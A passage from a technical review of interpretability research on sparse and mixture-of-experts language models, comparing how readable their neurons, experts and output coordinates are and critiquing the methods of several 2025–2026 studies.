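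| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, $M=1$ | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, $M=4$ | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, $M=32$ | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, $M=32$, $K=8$ | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model's neurons are far easier to describe than those of the dense model with $M=4$, although the two models have the same validation loss. Compared with the dense model of the same width ($M=32$), sparsity adds 0.199 to the score. Making the dense model 32 times wider adds only about half as much, 0.102.

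In the chess experiments, width alone seemed to help a good deal. This test probably gave a different result because it averages over random neurons, while coverage scores only the best neuron for each board fact. If widening a dense layer produces some good neurons but leaves the typical one about as hard to interpret as before, coverage should rise and the average score should barely move, which is roughly what happened.

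The dense models also use ReLU, because removing the limit on $K$ leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. Using ReLU in a wide layer was therefore not enough to make the typical neuron readable. This matters for MoE-X because it relies on ReLU for most of its sparsity, although its router and experts further reduce the number of active neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from sparsity rather than width. This is well supported for the widest comparison, but they report scores for only four of the 35 models, and none of those four is both narrow and sparse. A layer with 1,024 neurons and $K=8$ might be just as readable, or it might have too few neurons for each to have a single meaning. They have released all the models, so anyone could test this.

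It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from *training* with TopK and how much from cutting off weak activations. One could test this by applying TopK to the dense model with $M=32$ only when recording its neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, Ye and colleagues gained only about 0.06 by ignoring weak activations in this way. The two studies use different scoring procedures, but if the gain here were as small, most of the 0.199 would come from training with TopK.

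The test is fairly lenient about weak activations. Each neuron's description comes from its strongest activations, and the ten test texts that activate the neuron are also more likely to activate it strongly. Yang and colleagues instead sampled all activation levels equally.

Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons at several activation strengths and found a clear concept for each. A neuron in the third layer fires on "lesson" in phrases such as "learned a hard lesson", usually near the end of a story. At a tenth of its maximum activation, it still fires in phrases such as "learned that". Other neurons are less consistent. One in the fourth layer fires on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising, but its weak activations include ordinary words such as "that", "it" and "in", so a hard limit on the number of active neurons doesn't guarantee that a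 neuron's surviving activations all mean the same thing.

### The price of sparsity

Limiting a layer to a few active neurons makes prediction worse, and widening the layer can make up for it. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula for the validation loss:

$$L = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

Suppose a layer has $M=16$, or 4,096 neurons, and $K=64$. The formula gives

$$L = 1.696 \times 16^{-0.038} \times 64^{-0.015} = 1.696 \times 0.900 \times 0.940 \approx 1.434$$

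Cutting $K$ to 8 changes the last factor to 0.969 and raises the loss to 1.480. To bring it back down, $M$ has to grow by a factor of

$$8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$$

which means about 9,300 neurons. An eightfold cut in active neurons therefore costs a little more than a doubling in width. The confidence intervals for the two exponents allow a factor between about 1.9 and 3.0.

The formula fits well overall, with an $R^2$ of 0.944, but it is less accurate for the main model, where it predicts a loss of 1.441 and the actual loss is 1.466. Under the formula, that gap is equivalent to a 1.6-fold difference in width, so sparsity may hurt performance more at the sparse end of the grid than the factor of 2.3 implies.

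The factor also leaves out the step from a dense layer to $K=64$. The sparse model with 8,192 neurons only matches the loss of the dense model with 1,024, so in total it needs eight times the width for the same loss. It also needs more computation, because finding the eight largest activations requires computing all 8,192 pre-activations. That takes about 2.1 million multiplications per layer for each token, while the dense layer needs about 0.5 million for both of its matrices.

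Widening the layer also leaves more neurons dead. Neurons that never reach the top $K$ get no gradient, so they can't improve. Korznikov and colleagues count a neuron as dead if it fires on fewer than one in a million tokens. Every 1,000 training steps they gave new random weights to neurons that had almost stopped firing, but many died anyway. With $K=8$, 3.5 percent of neurons were dead at $M=32$ and 22.9 percent at $M=64$, so doubling the width from 8,192 to 16,384 neurons raised the number of live ones by only about 60 percent. They chose $M=32$ for the main model partly for this reason.

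### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

The earlier question about MoE-X, whether readable neurons also explain what the model does, has a partial answer here. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the main model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that reproduces it. They used much the same two tests as Arora and colleagues, but set neurons to zero instead of to their average activation:

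$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{full}}$ is the intact model's probability for the word, $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability with only the circuit's neurons running, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability with those neurons removed. An ideal circuit has $F=1$ and $C=0$.

Eleven neurons gave $F=0.96$ and $C=0.20$. With only these neurons running, the probability of "eat" was about 0.94, and without them it fell to about 0.19. Removing eleven random neurons had almost no effect. Some neurons in the circuit respond to single words such as "for" and "something", one represents hunger, and others in later layers promote "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

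They repeated the search for 15 other prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, 50 neurons or fewer were enough for $F \geq 0.95$, with a median of 12. Small circuits can still leave out a lot. For the prompt ending in "mirror", three neurons reproduced the prediction, but removing them left 90 percent of the probability in place, so other neurons evidently support the same word.

The circuits are small partly because few neurons are active. With eight active neurons per token in each of five layers, a ten-token prompt can involve at most 400 neurons. Korznikov and colleagues also searched separately for each prompt, so the same neurons might not explain a reworded version. They report no circuits for the dense models, so it is unclear how much of the simplicity comes from sparsity and how much from predicting easy words with a tiny model.

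### Testing autoencoders against known neurons

Nobody knows which features an SAE ought to find in an ordinary language model, but this model provides a natural reference because the MLP's output is exactly a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of the main model's third MLP and a transcoder to imitate that MLP. Each had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, matching the MLP.

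For each neuron's output vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, they found the most similar learned vector $\mathbf{r}_j$ and averaged the cosine similarities over all $N$ neurons:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,\cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{r}_j)$$

The transcoder's output vectors scored 0.709 and the SAE's decoder vectors 0.465, which correspond to angles of about 45 and 62 degrees. For comparison, the best of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.24. The transcoder also scored higher than the SAE with two other values of $K$ and two other sparsity methods, each over three random seeds. Its lowest score, 0.559, was above the SAE's highest, 0.469.

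The SAE failed on what should be an easy case. The outputs are sparse sums of fixed vectors, and the SAE has enough features to represent each vector exactly. It also reconstructed the outputs with a normalised squared error of only 0.036. A set of features can therefore reconstruct a layer's output accurately without matching the vectors that produced it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* had found something similar with artificial features.

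This weakens the SAE as a standard for judging MoE-X. MoE-X Small tied with an SAE on detection accuracy, but MoE-X's neurons are the units the model computes with, while well-described SAE features may not be. Equal scores could therefore understate how well MoE-X's neurons explain the model's computation. The result doesn't transfer directly, though, because Yang and colleagues trained their SAE on the residual stream, which has no known list of vectors.

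The comparison also assumes that the neurons are the correct features. An SAE is meant to separate concepts, but it scores lower if it separates two that a neuron mixes. It also scores lower if it merges two neurons that always fire together, which it can reasonably do. Most of the Sparse Transformer's neurons seem readable, but with a score of 0.866, some may not be. Scoring the SAE and transcoder features with the same automated test would show whether the SAE's description of the layer is worse or just different.

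### Compressing the sparse layer

Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to test whether compressing a wide sparse network produces polysemantic neurons. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192 sparse neurons in the model's third layer.

The dense neurons did become polysemantic. One of them combined sparse neurons that fire on "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and that predict body parts, verbs, the words "again" or "in", and expressions of time. The mixing was measured by how strongly each dense neuron fires when a given sparse neuron is active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 percent of the activity associated with one sparse neuron. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of a dense neuron's association.

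This asymmetry, which they call the expected signature of superposition, follows mostly from the number of neurons in each layer. If 8,192 sparse neurons each spread over 20 of 1,024 dense neurons, the average dense neuron serves 160 sparse ones. The weights provide better evidence. For each dense neuron, they averaged the weight vectors of its associated sparse neurons. That average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's real weights, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Compression can therefore produce polysemantic neurons by blending the weights of cleaner ones. This doesn't prove that polysemantic neurons in ordinary models arise the same way, since those models don't learn by imitating a sparse layer.

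### Simple stories and a single seed

All 35 models started from the same random seed, so the study can't show how much the losses or readability scores would vary between runs. The readability gain of 0.199 is probably too large to be chance, but the small differences in loss that determine the exponents are less certain.

Scale is a bigger limitation. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that five layers trained on children's stories can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. Eight active neurons per layer may be enough for a sentence about a hungry boy but far too few for a legal contract. *Spark Transformer* (2025) is somewhat encouraging because it activates only 8 percent of the MLP neurons in a Gemma-2 model with little loss of quality. But that is about 80 times the Sparse Transformer's share, and the goal was speed rather than readability.

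### Experts as a source of cheap width

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that expert layers could provide the extra width. Mixture-of-experts models are often 8 to 64 times as wide as a dense MLP without a proportional rise in computation, well above the factor of 2.3 from the researchers' formula. They did not train such a model, and their formula may not apply to one because it describes layers in which all neurons compete for the top $K$ places, whereas in an expert layer only neurons in the chosen experts can compete. Width from experts may therefore be worth less than the same width in a single layer.

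Elsewhere in the paper, they say that ordinary expert models don't aim at interpretability and that their active units "remain polysemantic". They cite Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, for this, but that paper doesn't test it. If the claim is right, experts alone won't produce readable neurons.

Guo and colleagues studied whole experts. They argue that the usual balancing loss makes experts alike by pushing similar tokens to different experts. They therefore fine-tuned several mixture-of-experts models with two added losses. One pushes the outputs of the experts chosen for a token towards right angles to each other, and the other makes the routing scores more varied. They measured overlap by counting how many of each token representation's nearest neighbours belong to a different expert. The new losses reduced this overlap by up to 45 percent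 and improved accuracy on most of their benchmarks.

None of these measurements concerns individual neurons, so the citation gives no evidence for the statement, which may still be true. An expert with a narrow specialty could have polysemantic neurons, and experts could have perfectly monosemantic neurons even if they all processed the same kinds of tokens. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examined neurons in ordinary expert models and reports that they are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense MLPs.

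## Whether ordinary expert models already have cleaner neurons

If ordinary top-k routing already gives a model cleaner neurons, less of MoE-X's improvement is due to its ReLU experts and sparsity-aware router. The chess results hint that it might, since Switch, an ordinary expert model, scored almost as well as MoE-X on coverage. Three later studies looked at this more directly, though none retrained MoE-X. They used toy networks, the neurons of released language models, and features of an expert layer's output.

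### Superposition in toy models with experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, added experts to the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition. The input $\mathbf{x}$ is a list of $n$ features, each of which is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each expert squeezes the input into $m$ dimensions and tries to rebuild it:

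$$\mathbf{h}^e = W^e\mathbf{x}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^e = \text{ReLU}\big((W^e)^\top\mathbf{h}^e + \mathbf{b}^e\big)$$

A learned router picks $k$ of the $E$ experts, and the output is the weighted sum of their reconstructions.

Column $i$ of $W^e$ is the arrow for feature $i$. Its length is close to 1 if the expert represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of the squared lengths, $\|W^e\|_F^2$, roughly counts the features that the expert represents. Dividing by $m$ gives the number of *features per dimension*. The three colour arrows in a plane have a value of 3/2 = 1.5, and any value above 1 means superposition. For a model with experts, Chaudhari and colleagues use

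$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e\,\frac{\|W^e\|_F^2}{m}$$

where $p_e$ measures how much the model uses expert $e$.

They gave 100 features to each of four networks with 20 hidden dimensions in total: a dense network, and networks with 4 experts of 5 dimensions, 10 experts of 2, and 20 experts of 1. The dense network had the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the number of experts rose. The dense network also had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed with more experts. Less superposition therefore came with higher loss, at least when the models had equal total parameters. This comparison favours the dense network because it used more computation per input, while the expert models used only a fifth to a quarter of their dimensions.

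Routing would make neurons cleaner by limiting which features can interfere. Any two features in a dense network may share dimensions, but a feature in an expert model shares them only with other features in the same expert. Elhage and colleagues had also expected experts to reduce superposition.

There is some doubt about the trend from 4 to 20 experts because Chaudhari and colleagues describe $p_e$ in the formula in two ways. If $p_e$ is the probability that expert $e$ runs, the values add up to $k$, and dividing by $k$ gives a proper average. If $p_e$ is the average gating weight, the values add up to 1, and dividing by $k$ would make the 20-expert network, which runs five experts, look five times less crowded than its experts are. This doesn't affect the comparison between the dense network and the four-expert network, which runs one expert at a time.

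### Why less superposition doesn't mean readable neurons

Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature monosemantic when its arrow overlaps little with the others. This definition concerns the angles between arrows and doesn't require any arrow to line up with a neuron. For example, two features might have the arrows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The arrows are at right angles, so neither feature interferes with the other, but both neurons respond to both features. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aim to reduce superposition rather than to align features with neurons.

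Their networks also have no reason to align the two. The hidden layer has no activation function, so the reconstruction depends on $W^e$ only through $(W^e)^\top W^e$. Rotating all of an expert's arrows by the same rotation $R$ leaves this product unchanged:

$$(RW^e)^\top(RW^e) = (W^e)^\top R^\top R\,W^e = (W^e)^\top W^e$$

A network with aligned neurons and one with thoroughly mixed neurons have the same loss. The exception is a network whose experts have one dimension each, because a dimension and a neuron are then the same thing.

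Even by the more lenient definition, many features stayed mixed. In another experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions, running one expert at a time, so each network had enough dimensions to give every feature its own. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature monosemantically, and the rest averaged 1.3 such features each. Starting the router so that each expert received its own set of features reduced the number with none to 335. A likely reason for the mixing is that the one expert that runs has to represent whatever features are present, including those that would fit better in another expert.

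### How k-sparse probing works

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) proposed *k-sparse probing*, which can be used to compare neurons in real language models on actual text. It trains a linear classifier to detect a concept from at most $k$ neurons. If a classifier using one neuron does nearly as well as one using 64, the layer has something close to a dedicated neuron for the concept. The concept is probably spread over several neurons if the score is poor at $k=1$ and improves steadily as $k$ grows.

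A simple way to choose the neurons is to compare average activations on tokens with the concept ($y=1$) and without it ($y=0$):

$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[z_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[z_j \mid y=0]\,\big|$$

The probe uses the $k$ neurons with the largest differences, and its score is the F1 on held-out tokens. Here $k$ is the number of neurons, not experts.

Gurnee and colleagues probed seven dense Pythia models for more than 100 features. Some middle-layer neurons seemed to represent a single context, such as French text. Setting one French neuron in the smallest model to zero raised the loss on French by 8 percent and barely affected other languages. Dense models can therefore have fairly clean neurons too, at least for broad and important features.

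But a high score at $k=1$ is only weak evidence that a neuron is monosemantic. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 compound words, such as "prime factors", they found many neurons that picked them out almost perfectly in the test data. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles explained less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings.

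Such errors are easy to miss when the test data have as many positive as negative examples. Suppose a concept occurs once in 1,000 tokens, and a neuron fires on every occurrence and on 2 percent of all other tokens. Its F1 score is about 0.99 on balanced data, but in ordinary text about 95 percent of its firings are on tokens where the concept is absent.

### Expert neurons against dense neurons

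In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee used this method on six dense models and six expert models. They tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX documents, 20 features of computer code, and 10 simple text patterns such as "contains a digit". For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive, and trained probes with $k$ from 1 to 64. They probed every layer of every model and every expert in the expert models, then kept the best result.

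The expert models scored higher than the dense models on nearly every concept. Their lead was largest at $k=1$, where they often had near-perfect scores while the dense models scored poorly. Herbst and colleagues plot the scores without listing them, so the size of the gap is hard to state more exactly. The researchers matched most models by active parameters, so the expert models might have done better simply because they had more total parameters. To test this, they compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which stores about 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token, with the dense OLMo-7B, and the expert model still did clearly better.

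The lead also grew as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8×7B, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, still beat the dense models but scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth. *The Expert Strikes Back* concludes, in its summary for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, that the move towards sparser routing is making AI more transparent by design.

### Whether routing explains the gap

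The comparison doesn't isolate routing from other differences between the models. The most important difference is how many chances each model has to produce a good score. At $k=1$, each dense layer or expert contributes the one neuron with the largest difference in average activation, and the reported score is the best of them all. OLMo-7B has 32 layers and so gets 32 chances, while OLMoE gets about 1,000. The number of chances also rises with routing sparsity:

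| Model | Experts running per token | Share of experts | Chances per concept (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8×7B | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 0.13 | 768 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 0.13 | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 6 of 66 | 0.09 | 1,848 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4 of 65 | 0.06 | 3,055 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.06 | 6,144 |

The trend that Herbst and colleagues attribute to sparser routing could come partly from having more experts to choose from, which could also affect the coverage results.

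The probes for experts also use fewer tokens, because Herbst and colleagues test each expert only on the tokens that the router sends to it, to measure how it represents the inputs it actually processes. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives about 310 of the 5,000 tokens on average, and a quarter of these, about 78, are left for the test, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer. For a probe that is right 85 percent of the time, the standard error of its accuracy is about 4 percentage points on 78 tokens and 1 point on 1,250. The best of thousands of such noisy scores can be well above 85 percent.

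Routing can also upset the balance between positive and negative examples. Suppose an expert specialises in LaTeX, and 95 percent of the test tokens it receives are positive examples of "inside a formula". A classifier that labels every token positive then has an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.67 on balanced data. Herbst and colleagues don't say whether they rebalanced the examples after filtering. If they didn't, some of the near-perfect scores may reflect how the router selected tokens rather than the neuron's selectivity.

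The gap may still be real, since it appears in all four groups of concepts and routing could well make neurons cleaner. A fairer test would split each dense layer into random blocks the size of an expert, so that both kinds of model have the same number of chances, and score all the probes on balanced samples of equal size. It would also help to compare models trained on the same data, with the same total number of neurons, that differ only in how many experts run.

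### What a whole expert responds to

Herbst and colleagues argue that if neurons are cleaner and the router sends each expert related inputs, a sentence can describe a whole expert. They had a language model label hundreds of experts, and most labels scored an F1 above 0.8 at predicting which texts strongly activated the expert. One expert, for instance, closes brackets in LaTeX.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, got much lower scores with the same labelling method. The average on OLMoE was 0.31, and 19 percent of experts scored zero. Their test was harder, however. Herbst and colleagues drew positive examples from an expert's strongest activations and used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so always answering "active" would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues sampled more ordinary activations and used 15 positive and 85 negative examples, which lowers that baseline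 to 0.26. The absolute scores are therefore not comparable, but the lower ones suggest that a short label misses much of what an expert does.

For each expert, Lasy and colleagues also took the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and grouped them by meaning. The 20 features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with 1 if each expert had a single topic and about 17 if the features were assigned at random. One expert responded to both C preprocessor commands and spices. They suggest that routers may combine unrelated features because features that rarely occur together interfere less.

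An expert that handles many unrelated subjects can still have monosemantic neurons, with some for code and others for spices. But the router then does less to narrow a neuron's meaning, because a neuron whose weights match both subjects will still receive inputs about both.

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) also found that single experts respond to unrelated things, but that tokens sent through the same sequence of experts across layers are more closely related. In gpt-oss-20b, one nine-layer sequence grouped "cholesterol" and "sugar" with the Spanish word for fat. The full sequence is therefore more informative than a single expert, though it doesn't show what any neuron represents.

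### Splitting features over experts

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, used sparse autoencoders to find out what each expert contributes in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models with the cleanest neurons by Herbst and colleagues' measure. They trained an autoencoder with about a million features on the experts' combined output at each of three layers.

The layer's output is $\mathbf{y} = \sum_j \omega_j\mathbf{u}_j$, where $\mathbf{u}_j$ is the output of expert $j$ and $\omega_j$ its gating weight. If SAE feature $i$ is active, its activation is a dot product with $\mathbf{y}$ plus a bias, so it splits into one term per expert:

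$$f_i = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{y} + b_i = \sum_j \omega_j\,(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j) + b_i$$

Suppose three experts have gating weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their outputs have dot products of 6, 2 and −1 with $\mathbf{w}_i$, and the bias is −0.5. The experts contribute 3, 0.6 and −0.2, and adding the bias gives a feature activation of 2.9. To turn the contributions into shares, Zhuo and colleagues ignore the bias and any negative terms, so the first expert gets 3/3.6, or 83 percent, and the second gets 17 percent. The contributions and bias add up exactly to the activation, but the shares leave out any suppression of the feature by experts.

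They averaged the shares over a large corpus and counted an expert as *dominating* a feature if its average share was at least 20 percent. In all three layers, more than half of the features had exactly one dominant expert, although eight experts run on each token. At layer 30, the largest contribution to an active feature averaged 51 percent, while the largest gating weight averaged only 23 percent. Some concentration would occur by chance. If seven experts made random contributions drawn from an exponential distribution, the largest would average 37 percent of the total. But chance alone would not make the same expert contribute the most to a feature across the corpus.

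Many experts had recognisable specialties. A language model judged that 87 percent of the sampled features dominated by one expert were about Java development, compared with 2 percent of those dominated by the other experts. Some experts combined unrelated subjects, such as algorithms and physical fitness, or Christian theology and role-playing games, much as Lasy and colleagues had found.

### Why the experts still needed an autoencoder

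The split shows how much each expert contributes to a feature, but it does not supply the features. Gating weights show only which experts ran, and the tokens sent to an expert are often uninformative. The most prominent tokens for the expert on algorithms and fitness, for example, were words such as "the", "and" and "of". Zhuo and colleagues used an SAE because they expected the model's own neurons to be polysemantic.

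If the neurons were clean enough, researchers could list the active ones in each expert. This would also avoid the SAE's reconstruction error, which leaves 8 to 25 percent of the output's variance unexplained, depending on the layer. Zhuo and colleagues did not test the neurons, so their choice of method is not evidence that the neurons are unreadable.

The same algebra could provide that test. An expert's output is itself a sum over its neurons, so its contribution to a feature splits further:

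$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j = \sum_n z_n\,(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_n)$$

where $z_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $\mathbf{v}_n$ its output vector. If one neuron usually supplied most of a feature's activation, the SAE would largely be rediscovering neurons, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found for part of the transcoders they studied. If the activation usually came from dozens of neurons, the experts would still be spreading features over them. A layer of this model has about 98,000 neurons and the SAE has ten times as many features, so they can't all match one to one.

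### What remains for ReLU experts and sparsity routing

Routing alone probably reduces interference between features, and it may give common concepts a better dedicated neuron somewhere in the model. But neither the toy networks nor the probes show that a typical neuron in an ordinary expert model has one meaning.

Routing also leaves many neurons active. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, eight experts of 768 neurons each run on every token. Their activation function rarely outputs an exact zero, so even with very sparse routing there are 6,144 neurons to examine in each layer. If ReLU left 8 percent of them active, as it did in the chess model with an ordinary router, about 490 would remain. ReLU experts are therefore still useful, and they also produced most of the gain in board reconstruction in the ablation.

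The case for the sparsity-aware router is weaker. It produced only small gains in the ablation, and none of the three later studies compared ways of choosing experts. MoE-X runs two of eight experts, the same share as Mixtral, which had the least clean neurons of the expert models in Herbst and colleagues' comparison. If sparser routing makes neurons cleaner, dividing the MoE-X layer into more, smaller experts might help more than changing how the router picks them.

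## Mixture of Wide Experts

Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, trained language models with 768 tiny experts in each layer, compared with eight in MoE-X. They tried to make the layer's *output coordinates* readable, which are the individual entries of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. They put no constraint on the hidden neurons, which are the units that Yang and colleagues read.

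### One expert per output coordinate

In their design, MoWE, the output vector has 768 entries and each expert owns one of them. The router picks 38 experts per token. Each of these reads the whole input vector, computes eight hidden neurons and combines them into a single number. For expert $e$, with gating weight $\omega_e$, hidden activations $\mathbf{z}^{(e)}$ and output weights $\mathbf{w}_e$, the output coordinate is

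$$y_e = \begin{cases} \omega_e\,\mathbf{w}_e\cdot\mathbf{z}^{(e)} & \text{if expert } e \text{ runs} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose two experts run on a token with gating weights of 0.5 each, one because the text mentions a time of day and the other because it mentions a price. In a standard layer with three output coordinates, the first expert might output (4, 2, 0) and the second (−4, 2, 6), so the layer outputs (0, 2, 3). The first coordinate is zero because the two experts' large contributions cancel, and the second mixes the two subjects equally. In MoWE, only the first expert might write to coordinate 1, with an output of 4, and only the second to coordinate 3, with an output of 6. The layer then outputs (2, 0, 3), and each non-zero value comes from one expert.

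When written as the wide MLP from earlier, both designs have 6,144 hidden neurons and an output matrix with 768 rows and 6,144 columns. In a standard expert layer, every entry of this matrix can be non-zero, so each hidden neuron can affect the whole output. MoWE restricts each column to one non-zero entry, and removing this restriction turns it back into a standard expert layer.

The separation holds only within one layer's output. Attention writes to every coordinate, and so do the experts in other layers. After layer 7, coordinate 402 of the residual stream contains what expert 402 of that layer wrote plus everything earlier layers wrote there.

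MoWE gives experts their own output coordinates, but it has only as many coordinates as the residual stream has entries. MoE-X, by contrast, adds hidden neurons to make room for more features. If a MoWE layer needs to write more than 768 features, or 1,536 if positive and negative values have different meanings, some coordinates must each represent several features.

### A task with 32 known causes

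Mankash and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data in which every example has one of 32 hidden causes. Each cause selects 18 bits of a 256-bit observation, which are on 85 percent of the time, and 8 bits of a 128-bit target, which are on 95 percent of the time. All other bits are on 2 percent of the time. The model must predict the target from the observation, so it has to infer the cause.

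The experiment compared a dense network, a standard expert network and MoWE, each trained twice. Both expert networks ran four of 32 experts per example, and each MoWE expert had its own four of the 128 coordinates. All three networks predicted 97.8 percent of the target bits correctly, which is about the most that the noise in the data allows.

The two routers were almost equally informative about the cause. *Mutual information* measures how much one learns about the cause from seeing which experts ran. It was 2.97 nats for the standard experts and 3.01 for MoWE. Identifying the cause perfectly would give $\ln 32 \approx 3.47$ nats.

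To find out whether the outputs kept the causes apart, they took the absolute correlation between each coordinate and each cause, and scaled the 32 values for a coordinate to sum to 1. With $p_c$ as the share for cause $c$, they calculated

$$\text{purity} = \max_c\, p_c, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c\Big)$$

$N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of causes that share the coordinate. For example, if one cause has a share of 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each, purity is 0.7 and the effective number is 2.6.

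MoWE's coordinates had higher purity and fewer effective causes than those of the standard expert network. Zeroing one MoWE expert's four coordinates also harmed predictions for fewer causes than zeroing four neighbouring coordinates in the standard network. The zeroing comparison slightly favours MoWE, because groups of four are arbitrary in a standard network. The single-coordinate results don't have this problem.

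Disjoint writing may help mostly by lining up each expert's contribution with particular coordinates, which nothing in a standard layer encourages. Interference between experts probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because the overlap between two standard experts' outputs averaged only about 1 percent of an expert's overlap with itself, though this average includes pairs that rarely run together. Outputs at right angles also count as having no overlap, even if they share coordinates, as the arrows in the toy networks could.

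The task suits MoWE very well because there are as many experts as causes, and only one cause occurs at a time. A page of text, by contrast, involves many concepts at once, drawn from far more than 768.

### Prediction in the language models

The language models have 19 layers and learned from 10 billion tokens, half from science documents and half from source code. Mankash and colleagues trained two models of each kind and matched MoWE to the dense model by computation per token:

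| Model | Total parameters | Multiplications per token | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5M | 133.2M | 2.452 |
| MoWE | 274.2M | 133.4M | 2.417 |
| Standard experts | 363.7M | 137.8M | 2.220 |

MoWE predicts slightly better than the dense model, with a perplexity of 11.2 compared with 11.6. The two dense runs differed by only 0.003 in evaluation loss and the two MoWE runs by 0.001, so this gap is probably not due to chance. The standard expert model does much better than both, at 9.2. It has the advantage of 3.3 percent more computation and about a third more parameters, all in the output matrices that MoWE cuts down. Even so, MoWE achieves only about 15 percent of the standard model's improvement over the dense one, so disjoint writing seems to lose most of the predictive benefit of experts.

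The dense baseline's MLPs are unusually narrow so that its computation matches MoWE's. Each has 455 hidden neurons for 768 input entries, whereas the usual ratio is four to one. In an earlier trial with 10 layers, a dense model with 4,355 hidden neurons and the same total parameters as MoWE reached a lower loss (2.83 against 2.96) after training on half as many tokens, although it used twice the computation per token.

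Balancing the experts matters more in MoWE than in a standard layer, because an expert that never runs leaves its output coordinate at zero. In small trials with 512 experts, one layer effectively used only 28 when training included a penalty on large router scores but no balancing loss. Adding a balancing loss with a coefficient of 0.0001 raised this to 474 and gave the best predictions. A coefficient of 0.05, without the penalty, spread tokens even more evenly but made predictions worse. On artificial data, stronger balancing also made the choice of experts much less informative about the input, largely as Guo and colleagues argued.

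### The specificity score

To score a coordinate, Mankash and colleagues ran 1,024 new texts through the model and found the token in each text where the coordinate was highest. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model, wrote a description from the 20 strongest texts, then rated from 0 to 10 how well it fitted the next 20. The raw score $r$ is the average rating divided by ten.

A vague description such as "source code" can get a high raw score while fitting hundreds of other coordinates equally well. They therefore rated the same texts against a description written for another coordinate in the same layer. If $q$ is the score of this borrowed description, then

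$$\text{specificity} = \frac{r-q}{1-q}$$

If a coordinate's own description scores 0.63 and the borrowed one scores 0.50, specificity is 0.13/0.50 = 0.26. If the borrowed one scores 0.16 instead, specificity is 0.47/0.84 = 0.56.

They scored 100 coordinates from each of the 19 layers. They did the same for coordinates after a random rotation and for features of sparse autoencoders fitted to the same output vectors:

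| Model | Units scored | Own description | Borrowed description | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Output coordinates | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Dense | Rotated coordinates | 0.567 | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| Dense | SAE features | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 |
| Standard experts | Output coordinates | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
| Standard experts | Rotated coordinates | 0.633 | 0.484 | 0.289 |
| MoWE | Output coordinates | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
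| MoWE | Rotated coordinates | 0.633 | 0.403 | 0.384 |
| MoWE | SAE features | 0.619 | 0.143 | 0.556 |

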